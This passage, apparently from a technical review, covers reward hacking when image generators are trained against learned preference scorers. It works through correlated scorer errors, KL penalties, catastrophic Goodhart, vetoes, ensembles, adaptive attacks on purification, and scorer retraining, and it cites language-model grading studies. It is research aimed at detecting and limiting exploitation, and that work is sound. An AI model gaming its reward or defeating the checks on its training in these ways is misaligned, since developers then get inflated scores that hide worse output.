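### Why held-out scorers miss shared errors

A held-out scorer is cheap enough to run on thousands of pictures after every few training steps. It works well when its errors are unrelated to those of the training scorer. To see what happens when they are related, split each scorer's output into parts:

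training scorer = h + c + a

held-out scorer = h + c + b

Let the training scorer's output be h + c + a and the held-out scorer's be h + c + b, where h is the true preference, c is the error both scorers share, and a and b are their separate errors. Suppose training lowers h by 0.3, raises c by 0.5 and a by 0.4, and leaves b unchanged. The training score then rises by 0.6 and the held-out score by 0.2, although people like the pictures less. Averaging ten held-out scorers won't fix this if all ten share c.

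The shared error can come from CLIP, which HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all use. The aesthetic predictor receives only a CLIP embedding, so if a bent racket and a straight one have nearly the same embedding, it can't give them very different scores. Training HPSv2 and PickScore adjusts CLIP's weights, so these scorers could learn the difference, but only if enough human choices in their training data depend on it.

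Scorers with different networks can still make the same errors if they were trained on similar pictures or on ratings from people with similar habits. For example, two preference models trained mainly on output from Stable Diffusion may both be unreliable on the unusual pictures that a newer generator produces. Gao and colleagues warn that learned scorers are substantially correlated with each other.

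Shekhar and Zhang's results show how much the choice of held-out scorer can matter. The table gives scores for their consistency model before and after training on HPSv2.

| Held-out scorer | Before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.005 | 6.538 | 6.394 |
| PickScore | 21.18 | 21.29 | 21.69 |
| ImageReward | 0.023 | 0.298 | 0.651 |
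| CLIPScore | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.263 |

A developer who checked only the aesthetic predictor would choose the generator trained without a penalty, but the one trained with a penalty scores higher on CLIPScore, PickScore and ImageReward. Checking only whether these held-out scores had fallen would reveal the difference on CLIPScore alone, because PickScore and ImageReward also rose without the penalty, though by less than with it.

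A more useful check combines scorers that use different networks and were trained on different data. After training a generator on a preference model, a developer could run an object detector to see whether the requested objects are still there, and use DINOv2 to compare the pictures with photographs. If one of these scores falls, somebody still has to look at the pictures to tell whether they are worse or just different.

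### Human votes and inspection

Human votes measure the true preference more directly, but small differences take many votes to detect. With 400 independent votes, a 55% win rate is barely distinguishable from an even split, and a 52% win rate requires about 2,500. A developer who wants to find the peak of the curve needs that many votes for each of several saved versions of the generator.

The question people are asked also matters. People shown one pair of pictures may choose the more colourful one without realising how tiring a whole set of such pictures would be. They also can't notice a loss of variety if they see only one picture from each generator. Gao and colleagues point out that human choices can differ from what people really want, an error their synthetic experiment didn't include.

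Looking through the pictures can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the bear's head on a human body. This is most informative when the developer compares the base model and several saved versions using the same prompts and starting noise, and chooses the prompts before seeing the results. Each prompt also needs several samples of starting noise, because a single good picture of a raccoon washing dishes won't show that the generator now draws the same raccoon in the same kitchen every time.

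## Limiting and combining rewards

A developer with an imperfect scorer can still limit how hard a generator optimises against it. Training, unlike best-of-n selection, doesn't limit how far the output can move from the base model, so developers often penalise that movement. They also combine scorers, so that a picture has to do well on more than one to earn a high reward.

### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training solves this problem:

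maximise over p: E[r(x)] − b·KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution of pictures for a prompt, p is the tuned generator's, and b is the strength of the penalty. The best possible p, described earlier in connection with the loss of variety, is

p(x) = p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model draws one picture 1,000 times less often than another, the rarer picture needs a reward advantage of b·ln 1,000, or about 6.9b, to become equally common. Rarity therefore protects against an exploit only if the exploit's reward isn't too high.

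Suppose 60% of the base model's pictures are good and get a reward of 1, and 39.9% are plain and get 0. The remaining 0.1% contain a pattern that fools the scorer into giving 5. The formula gives these results:

| Penalty strength b | Good pictures | Plain pictures | Exploits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 70.6% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 74.9% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 1.09 |
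| 0.5 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 82.0% | 4.27 |

At b = 1 the penalty works fairly well, since three quarters of the pictures are good. At half that value the exploit dominates and the average reward almost quadruples, so a developer who chose b for the highest reward would pick the worst setting in the table.

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two distributions of finished pictures directly. For a generator that adds random noise at each denoising step, the program instead adds up

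‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

over the steps, where μ and μ₀ are the averages that the tuned and base models predict from the same unfinished picture and σ is the size of the noise. On average, this total is at least as large as the divergence between the finished pictures. The penalty that preserved image quality in the Flow-GRPO experiments was of this kind.

### When a small divergence hides a large error

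Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer makes extreme errors often enough. Their result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k.

For example, suppose the base model's chance of drawing a picture with a reward above t is 1/t³, so about one picture in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A tuned generator could draw such pictures 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model. Its average reward would rise by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead drew pictures with rewards above a million, but only one picture in 100,000, its average reward would again rise by about 15, while the divergence would be 0.0003.

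If those rewards are errors, people would notice almost no improvement, because nearly all the pictures come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

With a light-tailed reward, extreme values are too rare for this to work. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), the divergence needed for a given gain no longer shrinks towards zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the scorer's error is light-tailed and independent of the true preference, and the true preference has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true preference without limit.

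Independence is a demanding condition, and errors can violate it even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a scorer judges excellent and terrible pictures perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores would then go almost entirely to middling pictures. Kwa and colleagues give a version of this example in which selecting for ever higher scores brings the true preference back to its original average. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

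Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two real scorers that grade text. The scores of 16,000 answers from a language model looked light-tailed, but one scorer's results on random text were harder to classify. The team also used an optimiser to search for high-scoring text. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, too little to be a useful exploit. A stronger search might find higher-scoring text, and the team didn't test image scorers.

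A reward with an upper limit can't produce the catastrophic case. Many image rewards have one, including checklist scores and the probability that a judge answers "yes". But an upper limit doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In the worked example, no picture scored above 5, and the exploit still made up 82% of the output at b = 0.5.

### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

A KL penalty also slows useful learning, because it applies to pictures that deserve their high rewards. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to penalise only pictures whose reward looks suspicious. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and changed the method in three ways.

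The program calculates the share of the batch that each picture outscores on the training reward. It then subtracts the average share that the picture outscores on two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, to get a suspicion score. For example, a picture that outscores 95% of the batch on the reward, but only 30% and 40% on the other two scorers, gets a suspicion score of 0.60. The KL penalty initially applies only to the 10% of pictures with the highest suspicion scores. That percentage rises or falls slightly if the average suspicion score moves outside its recent range.

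The program also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the generator's divergence from the reference passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at most. This lets the generator keep improving, but its total distance from the original base model has no limit.

To preserve variety, the program multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3 embeddings. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so bad pictures get no bonus for looking unusual.

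The table shows the results of 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, the object-detection reward. The other scores come from the more varied DrawBench prompts.

| | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO with ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
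| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as much from the reward as training without a penalty did, and caused far less damage. But the improvement in ImageReward is weak evidence of better pictures, because ImageReward helped decide which pictures to penalise. Scores from PickScore and HPSv3, which were not used in training, ended slightly below the base model's. The diversity measure is not independent of training either, because it uses the same DINOv3 network as the training bonus.

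A separate test gives better evidence that the generator had learned something useful. In it, He and colleagues trained the generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO without a penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%.

The suspicion score will miss an exploit that also fools ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. It may also flag a correct but dull picture, since drawing the right number of cups doesn't make a picture more beautiful.

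### Stopping before the damage

Stopping early is the easiest limit to apply, and it works with any training method. The developer saves the generator at intervals and keeps the version that people like best. But it is hard to know when to stop without running a large human study at each interval.

Simple statistics may not reveal when reward hacking starts, according to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. The researchers trained a generator on four scorers and made 50 pictures from one prompt at each of several stages. Human experts judged that HPS began to cause reward hacking at step 200, but the averages and standard deviations of the four scores showed no clear break there. A measure of how far each score's distribution had moved from a reference did jump at step 200, but it jumped for all four scorers, fell back at step 300 and then rose again.

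The example is odd because the paper defines reward hacking as requiring a rising score, yet the average HPS score for that prompt fell slightly between steps 100 and 200. The experts may have been right that the pictures were getting worse, but it isn't clear from these numbers that HPS was the cause.

The researchers therefore had GPT-4o inspect the pictures every 100 steps, after giving it examples of the damage each scorer typically causes. Its verdicts on 200 test samples matched human experts' verdicts 90.5% of the time. When GPT-4o detected damage, the program removed the scorer responsible and went back to an earlier version of the generator. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. This method applies early stopping to one scorer at a time, and it depends on the damage resembling the examples.

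### Why averaging scorers helps only in part

An ensemble combines the outputs of several scorers, usually by averaging them. As with held-out scorers, the errors that all the scorers share remain, and the optimiser can still exploit them. Suppose each scorer's error has a standard deviation of 1, and any two scorers' errors correlate at 0.5. Averaging four scorers lowers the standard deviation to 0.79, and averaging a hundred lowers it only to 0.71.

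Experiments on language models show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of separately pretrained scorers with ensembles of scorers that started from one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. Both did better than a single scorer, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. Even those didn't eliminate reward hacking, because sometimes every member made similar errors.

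In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models graded another model's answers to school mathematics problems. Combining their grades made the reward less erratic than using a single grader. But as with a single grader, the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Disagreement between scorers isn't always a good warning sign either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which disagreement within an ensemble of text scorers was only weakly related to their errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to all the scorers coming from one language model. GARDO compares scorers with different designs and training data, which should make disagreement more informative.

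Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusion for image generators. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO didn't remove structural faults, which neither scorer reliably penalises. Adding ArtifactReward helped.

### Aiming for scores that good pictures can reach

A weighted sum of scores can rise while one of them falls. In the Pareto study, training a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered HPS by 2.8% and the score from HP, a newer preference model, by 4.4%. To add all these scores together, a developer would have to find good weights by trial and error.

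The study's method, PG-OT, avoids fixed weights by using *Pareto dominance*. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. Before training, the program makes 50 pictures for each prompt and keeps the scores of those that no other picture dominates. These scores form the prompt's Pareto front. During training, the program takes new pictures that the front dominates and moves their scores towards it:

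1. It calculates the squared distance between each new picture's scores and each point on the front.
2. It finds a low-cost way to match the new pictures with points on the front, using a method called optimal transport.
3. It sends the gradient of the total cost back through the last two denoising steps.

After GPT-4o has removed the unreliable scorers, the program stops using the fixed front and compares pictures with better ones from the current batch.

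Earlier methods minimise a constant minus the weighted reward. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so these methods keep pushing the score upwards, however high it already is. This explains reward hacking better than the researchers' argument, which partly blames using the same constant for every prompt when a good picture for one prompt may score lower than a good picture for another. The fixed Pareto front gives the generator a place to stop, at scores the base model has already reached in 50 attempts.

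PG-OT raised all four scores for 17.1% of test prompts, compared with 13.7% for the best rival, and lowered all four for 2.4%. Human annotators preferred its pictures to those of the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, in 76.3% of comparisons. They preferred its pictures 79.6% of the time over those from the weighted-sum method, but only 61.3% of the time over those from training on HP alone.

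Much of the gain may therefore come from using a better scorer. HP and ICT, the two scorers that passed GPT-4o's checks, come from earlier work by several of the same researchers. The human study may also be smaller than the paper's 300 prompts suggest, because every reported percentage matches a whole number of wins out of 93. If each comparison used 93 votes, the 61.3% result has a margin of error of about 10 points.

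### The Arena study

Arena runs a public leaderboard where people compare pictures from two unnamed generators and vote for the better one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Yuanhao Ban and colleagues at Arena and UCLA used these votes to train generators, then tested the results with new voters.

Their preference model is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, trained further on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. They used it as the reward to train FLUX.2 [dev], an open generator with 32 billion parameters, with DiffusionNFT. They repeated the experiments with PickScore as the reward.

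Training on either preference model alone hardly helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the tuned generator's pictures with the base model's on 1,000 prompts from real users. It chose the tuned generator's pictures 50.7% of the time when the generator had been trained on the Arena preference model, and 46.1% when it had been trained on PickScore. These figures are for the best of five saved versions of each generator. With further training, the reward kept rising, but the pictures left out more and more of what was in the prompts.

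Ban and colleagues therefore added two checklists, which a vision-language judge answers for each picture:

- The faithfulness checklist asks whether the picture shows what the prompt requested, with 18 questions per prompt on average. If the answer to "is there a mandala?" is no, the program also marks "is the mandala symmetrical?" as no.
- The constraint checklist asks whether the picture is free of unwanted additions. It applies only to prompts that call for strict obedience, about 31% of the training set. A prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so an added garden costs nothing.

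The program rescales the preference score and each checklist score by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then adds them with equal weights.

After training with this reward, the team looked through 205 of the generator's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled writing, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt specified another style. The team wrote a detector for each. The writing detector uses the judge to check a single picture. The style detector checks whether the new picture looks more like a photograph than the base model's picture for the same prompt, and it runs only when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style.

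### A veto instead of a bonus

The obvious way to use a detector is to add a reward for passing it. But the generator can then collect that reward without improving anything else. A nearly empty picture contains no garbled writing, for example. Ban and colleagues used a veto instead. If z is the rescaled preference score and v is 1 when a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the new score is

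z − v·max(z, 0)

If a picture with a preference score of z = 1.5 contains garbled writing, its score drops to 0. A picture with z = −0.5 stays at −0.5 with or without the writing. Pictures with garbled writing therefore can't earn an above-average preference score, and clean pictures get no bonus that the generator could exploit.

The veto did much better than the bonus. With the Arena preference model, the win rate over the base model was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% with the bonus. With PickScore, the rates were 57.1% and 41.9%.

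The veto doesn't remove all the reward for the exploit, because a picture with garbled writing can still earn points from the checklists. Detectors also cover only the exploits somebody has noticed, so a generator that found a third one would keep its reward until the team inspected the pictures again and wrote another detector.

The team made the final generator by averaging the weight changes from two training runs, one with the detectors and one without. The table gives win rates over the base model, according to two automated judges.

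| Training | Arena model, Gemini | PickScore, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Plus faithfulness checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| Plus constraint checklist | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| Plus detectors | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Final generator | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

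Training on the faithfulness checklist alone gave only 0.366, so the checklists can't replace a preference model. It also washed out detail and dropped the requested style and scenery.

With the detectors, the generator won more comparisons for clean writing and for accuracy to the prompt, but its overall win rate didn't rise. The two runs lost clearly to the base model on 204 and 234 prompts, with only 92 prompts in common, which may be why averaging the runs helped. Averaging two saved versions from a single run gave a lower win rate, 0.644 with the Arena model and 0.561 with PickScore.

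### More votes, and a test with new voters

More preference data improved the results, with diminishing returns. Ban and colleagues saved the Arena preference model at several points in its training and used each version with both checklists. The generator's win rate rose from 0.537 when the preference model had learned from about 10,000 votes to 0.607 with 100,000. It was 0.611 with 500,000 votes and 0.642 with all the votes, a fiftyfold increase over 100,000.

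Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so another run could change the smaller differences. They also used the same 1,000 prompts to have Gemini choose the best of five saved versions and to report that version's win rate, which makes the reported figures somewhat too high. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, not used for that choice, the final generator's win rate was 0.601. Gemini models also wrote the checklist questions, so the judge may share some of the reward's biases. GPT-5.4 gave the final Arena-trained generator a win rate of only 0.572, and it disagreed with Gemini about which preference model was worse to train on alone.

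The live leaderboard provides much stronger evidence. In blind votes against other generators, the original FLUX.2 [dev] was rated 1132.8, with a margin of error of 14 points. The version trained with both checklists reached 1190.3, and the final version reached 1202, with a margin of 13. If Arena's ratings follow the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means that people would prefer the final version to the original about 60% of the time, a real improvement but a smaller one than Gemini's 66% suggests. The detectors and the averaging together account for only 12 of the 69 points, a difference within the margin of error.

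These voters use the same website as the people whose votes trained the preference model, so the result shows that the method pleases Arena's users. Other groups might respond differently.

Ban and colleagues also trained Ideogram 4, which had been the highest-rated open generator on the leaderboard. Because training could badly damage its ability to draw text, they added a reward for accurate writing to every run. With only that reward and the Arena preference model, the tuned generator had a win rate of 0.266 against its own base model. Adding both checklists raised it to 0.553. In live votes, the generator's rating rose from 1204 to 1224, with margins of 4 and 13 points respectively.

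## Making scorers harder to fool

Penalties, vetoes and early stopping limit how far a generator can exploit a scorer's errors, but they don't correct them. Developers can also change the scorer itself or how they use its output. Most tests of these defences use no-reference quality metrics, because researchers already have strong attacks on those metrics and thousands of pictures with human ratings.

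### Cleaning the picture before scoring it

*Purification* alters a picture before the metric scores it, to break up any adversarial pattern that depends on exact pixel values. If P is the alteration, the score becomes f(P(x)) instead of f(x). P can be as simple as flipping the picture or saving it as a JPEG. A more elaborate method, DiffPure, adds enough random noise to mask the pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove both.

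Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics*, tested 16 purification methods against ten attacks, mainly on the metric Linearity. Flipping the pictures brought their scores closest to those of the untouched versions, with an average error of 7.7%. DiffPure followed by sharpening came next at 8.2%, but it processed only about 3 pictures a second, compared with 37 for flipping.

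Flipping works only while the attacker doesn't know about it. An attacker who does can flip the picture, attack it and flip it back, so that the defence's own flip gives the metric exactly the picture the attacker designed. A fair test therefore needs an *adaptive* attack, which maximises f(P(x′)) instead of f(x′). A generator that trains on a purified score is always an adaptive attacker, because its reward includes P.

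*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2024) tested 25 defences against 14 attacks on seven no-reference metrics, using up to 1,000 pictures from KonIQ-10k. The table shows some of the purification results. Agreement is the rank correlation between the metric's scores and human ratings. Error is the average difference between the original picture's score and the attacked picture's score after purification, as a percentage of the metric's range.

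| Defence | Agreement, no attack | Agreement, ordinary attack | Error, ordinary attack | Agreement, adaptive attack | Error, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 | 60% | – | – |
| Flipping | 0.768 | 0.710 | 10% | 0.356 | 88% |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 0.703 | 12% | 0.651 | 32% |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 0.693 | 17% | 0.567 | 56% |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 0.598 | 14% | 0.241 | 81% |
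| Rotation | 0.667 | 0.582 | 11% | 0.502 | 19% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 | 18% | 0.278 | 49% |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 0.549 | 17% | 0.466 | 28% |

Under adaptive attack, rotation had the smallest error, but a version of JPEG compression that lets gradients through kept the scores most in agreement with human judgments. The two measures can differ because an attack that raises every picture's score equally doesn't change the ranking. Results varied so much between metrics and attacks that small differences between defences mean little. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that no defence works in every situation.

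Some defences made the metrics much less accurate even without an attack. DiffPure cut agreement with human ratings from 0.748 to 0.566. It had looked like the best all-round method in the earlier purification study, but that study compared scores on purified pictures with the metric's own scores on clean pictures, not with human ratings. A quality metric is supposed to give grainy pictures lower scores, which it can't do if a purifier has already removed the grain.

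Purification may be more useful for checking a generator that was trained on the ordinary score. Such a generator has not adapted to purification, so a sharp fall in its scores after flipping or JPEG compression would suggest that it had learned to add invisible patterns. The check would miss excessive colour, which neither alteration removes.

Gushchin and colleagues trained a small network to undo one colour attack, using examples of the attack's effects. The network brought scores to within about 4% of the originals for that attack, but left errors of 55% to 59% for the strongest noise-like attacks. A generator's over-saturated picture is harder to correct because there is no original to restore.

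### Averaging over random noise

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of a picture, scores each copy and combines the results. It can provide a guarantee that purification doesn't. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attacker changes the picture by a total distance of at most ε, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If the program takes the median of the noisy scores, the attacked picture's median must lie between these two percentiles of the original picture's noisy scores:

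Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If ε is half of σ, the median can move only as far as the 31st or 69th percentile. The guarantee is useful only if the scores at those percentiles are close together.

In the defence benchmark, the best smoothing methods used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before scoring it. Their agreement with human ratings was 0.78 without an attack and 0.76 with one. Gushchin and colleagues tested them on only ten pictures per attack because smoothing takes a lot of computation. These methods also sort pictures into 12 quality classes, so they can't rank two similar pictures that fall in the same class, which best-of-n selection and GRPO often need to do.

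The guarantees cover only very small changes. The methods that sort pictures into classes guaranteed that the class would stay the same for changes of up to about 0.19. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that distance evenly over a 512 × 384 colour picture moves each value by about a sixteenth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The defences withstood larger attacks in the tests, but without a guarantee.

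*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to the picture's features instead of the picture itself, to avoid hiding the damage that the metric should detect. The metric's main network converts the picture into features, which an added module reduces to 512 numbers. The program then makes 2,000 noisy copies of these numbers, scores each copy with a small second network and takes the median score. The main network therefore runs only once per picture.

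To translate noise in the features into a limit on changes to the picture, they calculate

ε = σ_f / ‖J‖

where σ_f is the size of the feature noise and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a tiny change to the picture. The formula treats the network as linear near the picture, so the resulting guarantee is only approximate. Shumitskaya and colleagues report agreement with human ratings up to 30.9% higher than with earlier certified defences, and 69.9% better robustness in tests with actual attacks.

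Smoothing by averaging would not protect the weighted-sum scorer described earlier. Random noise raises and lowers its score equally, so the average is the original score, and the attacker still gains 0.59. Averaging helps only where a scorer's output rises and falls over distances similar to the size of the noise.

Adversarial training can reduce the sensitivity itself, but it complicates the labels. An attack doesn't change whether a photograph shows a cat, but it can make the picture look slightly worse, so the original human rating may be too high. Gushchin and colleagues lowered the rating according to how much the picture had changed, measured by either LPIPS or an older similarity formula, SSIM. SSIM with a small attack budget of 2/255 worked best. Larger budgets during training made the scorers less robust overall but more accurate on clean pictures, the reverse of the usual trade-off.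 The team tested only two scorers because of the computation required.

### Rewarding the lowest nearby score

Retraining a preference model to resist attacks would be even more expensive. RSA-FT, which Kim and Sim published in March 2026, instead changes the signal that the generator receives from an existing scorer. It treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack and replaces the reward r(x) with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of the picture:

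r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of r(x + δ)

Suppose picture A scores 0.30 and its lowest-scoring neighbour scores 0.29, while picture B scores 0.32 but has a neighbour that scores 0.27. Ordinary training favours B, and RSA-FT favours A.

Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so the program takes one step against the gradient:

r̃(x) ≈ r( x − ρ·∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

It also applies the same idea to the generator's weights, borrowing from a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation. Each update works as follows:

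1. The generator makes a picture from random noise and a prompt.
2. The program calculates the small change to the picture that would lower the reward fastest.
3. It calculates the small change to the generator's weights that would lower the reward fastest, and applies this temporarily.
4. It generates the picture with the altered weights, adds the change from step 2 and calculates the reward's gradient.
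5. It uses that gradient to update the original weights.

The program treats both changes as fixed when it calculates the final gradient. Kim and Sim set both distances to 0.01 after trying values ten times larger and smaller.

They motivate the method with an experiment on *sharpness*, the average difference between a picture's reward and the lowest reward nearby. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the reward's sharpness along with two held-out scores. These scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward.

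The correlation doesn't show that sharpness caused the lower scores. All three quantities change during training, and any two that change steadily will correlate. The held-out scorers are also only a substitute for human ratings here, and PickScore may share errors with HPSv2.

The training results are stronger evidence. Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four gradient methods: ReFL, AlignProp, a version of DRaFT, and DRTune, which calculates gradients for only a tenth of the denoising steps. All the generators were trained on HPSv2. The table gives their DrawBench scores with and without RSA-FT. The untrained generator scored 24.02 on HPSv2.1, 21.02 on PickScore and −0.147 on ImageReward.

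| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 → 31.16 | 21.34 → 21.52 | 0.477 → 0.540 |

Every score rose, including HPSv2.1, so RSA-FT didn't protect the held-out scores simply by slowing the optimisation. With DRaFT, RSA-FT also turned a slight fall in PickScore into a slight rise. The large gain for AlignProp is less impressive because AlignProp alone barely improved the generator in this test. Prabhudesai and colleagues had obtained a much larger rise in HPSv2 with AlignProp, though they used different training settings.

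Each of the two changes usually helped on its own, but with DRTune, either change alone lowered PickScore on a second set of prompts from 21.91 to 21.83. Both together gave 21.92. On the newer FLUX.1-dev, adding RSA-FT to ReFL raised HPSv2.1 only from 30.16 to 30.32 and PickScore from 22.57 to 22.64.

RSA-FT doesn't always keep the generator closer to the base model. The FID between the tuned and untuned generators' pictures fell from 76.36 to 48.70 with ReFL, but rose from 88.82 to 92.92 with DRTune. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 people, which they say supports the method but was too small for firm conclusions.

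In theory, local flatness can't remove a broad bias. For a small ρ, the new reward is approximately

r̃(x) ≈ r(x) − ρ·‖∇r(x)‖

which is the old reward minus a penalty for steepness. Suppose a scorer adds the same amount for every extra unit of colour. The slope is then the same for dull and vivid pictures, so both get the same penalty, and the generator has as much reason to add colour as before.

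The neighbourhood is also tiny. If 0.01 is a Euclidean distance, as the formula implies, spreading it over a 512 × 512 colour picture changes each value by about 0.00001, hundreds of times less than the smallest 8-bit step, so a saturated picture's neighbours are just as saturated. Such a small step makes it unclear how much of the improvement comes from avoiding adversarial patterns and how much from training that works better in general.

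### Retraining the scorer during optimisation

A fixed scorer does not improve when pictures fool it. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore update the scorer while the generator trains. Their method, Adv-GRPO, uses an idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains two networks together: a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones.

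Adv-GRPO uses reference pictures from Qwen-Image, another generator, in place of real photographs. In the version based on PickScore, Stable Diffusion 3 makes 16 pictures per prompt and trains on their scores with GRPO. If its pictures score higher on average than the reference pictures, the program treats this as a sign of possible reward hacking. It then updates the last two layers of PickScore's image network to lower

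−log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated))

where R is the score. This raises the reference pictures' scores and lowers the generated ones. If the generated pictures have stronger colours than the references, strong colour becomes evidence that a picture is generated, and the updated scorer can penalise it. RSA-FT has no comparable way to correct a visible bias.

A second version replaces the preference model with DINOv2. The program leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small classifier on its embeddings to tell reference pictures from generated ones. The reward weights the classifier's output for the whole picture at 70% and its average output for randomly chosen patches at 30%. The classifier gets ten updates for every generator update.

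Mao and colleagues had 12 experts compare pictures for quality, aesthetics and match to the prompt. The table shows how often the experts preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures.

| Reward in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Criterion | Preferred Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| PickScore | Untuned Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINOv2 | Untuned Stable Diffusion 3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
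| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO trained on similarity to the references | Image quality | 66.3% |
| DINOv2 | Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

The 70.0% result is good evidence that retraining helped, because both generators reached almost the same PickScore, 22.78 for Adv-GRPO and 22.82 for Flow-GRPO. But the Flow-GRPO generator was apparently trained without a KL penalty, which made it easy to beat. The number of human judgements is also unclear, because the main text gives 12,000 while the appendix describes 100 questions with three answers each.

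Retraining didn't remove all of PickScore's bias. The Adv-GRPO version's images looked more attractive than the untuned generator's but still lost some quality. The DINOv2 version improved on the untuned generator for all three criteria. Some of this improvement may come from copying Qwen-Image, the stronger generator that produced the reference pictures. Copying doesn't explain all of it, because more than 70% of the time, for both quality and aesthetics, the experts preferred Adv-GRPO to a generator trained directly on those pictures.

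A retrained scorer can still be exploited. It is trained to tell two sets of pictures apart, and it can use any difference between them, including a faint texture from the way Qwen-Image builds a picture. The generator could then raise its reward by copying that texture. The classifier retrained on fooling images, described earlier, relied on a similar shortcut.

The generator can also learn the reference pictures' faults. When Mao and colleagues used anime or science-fiction references, the generator adopted those styles, so the choice of references determines what gets rewarded. They list "richer color saturation" among the benefits of the DINOv2 version, although other researchers treat strong saturation as a symptom of reward hacking. The DINOv2 classifier also doesn't receive the prompt, so in principle it could reward a picture that looks like the references but doesn't match the prompt.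 The experts saw no decline in how well pictures matched their prompts after about 1,000 training steps.

The team reports in an appendix that the generated pictures scored higher than the references throughout training, so by the team's own warning sign, the problem never fully went away. Scores from a changing scorer are also hard to compare over time, since the same picture can score differently after each update. A developer still needs a fixed held-out scorer, and preferably people, to judge progress.

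### Larger networks and wider data

A preference model with a larger network and more varied training pictures might make fewer errors to begin with. HPSv3 has both, and Ma and colleagues tested how much each part of its design contributed. The table shows how often different versions, all trained on HPSv3's data, predicted the human choice on four test sets.

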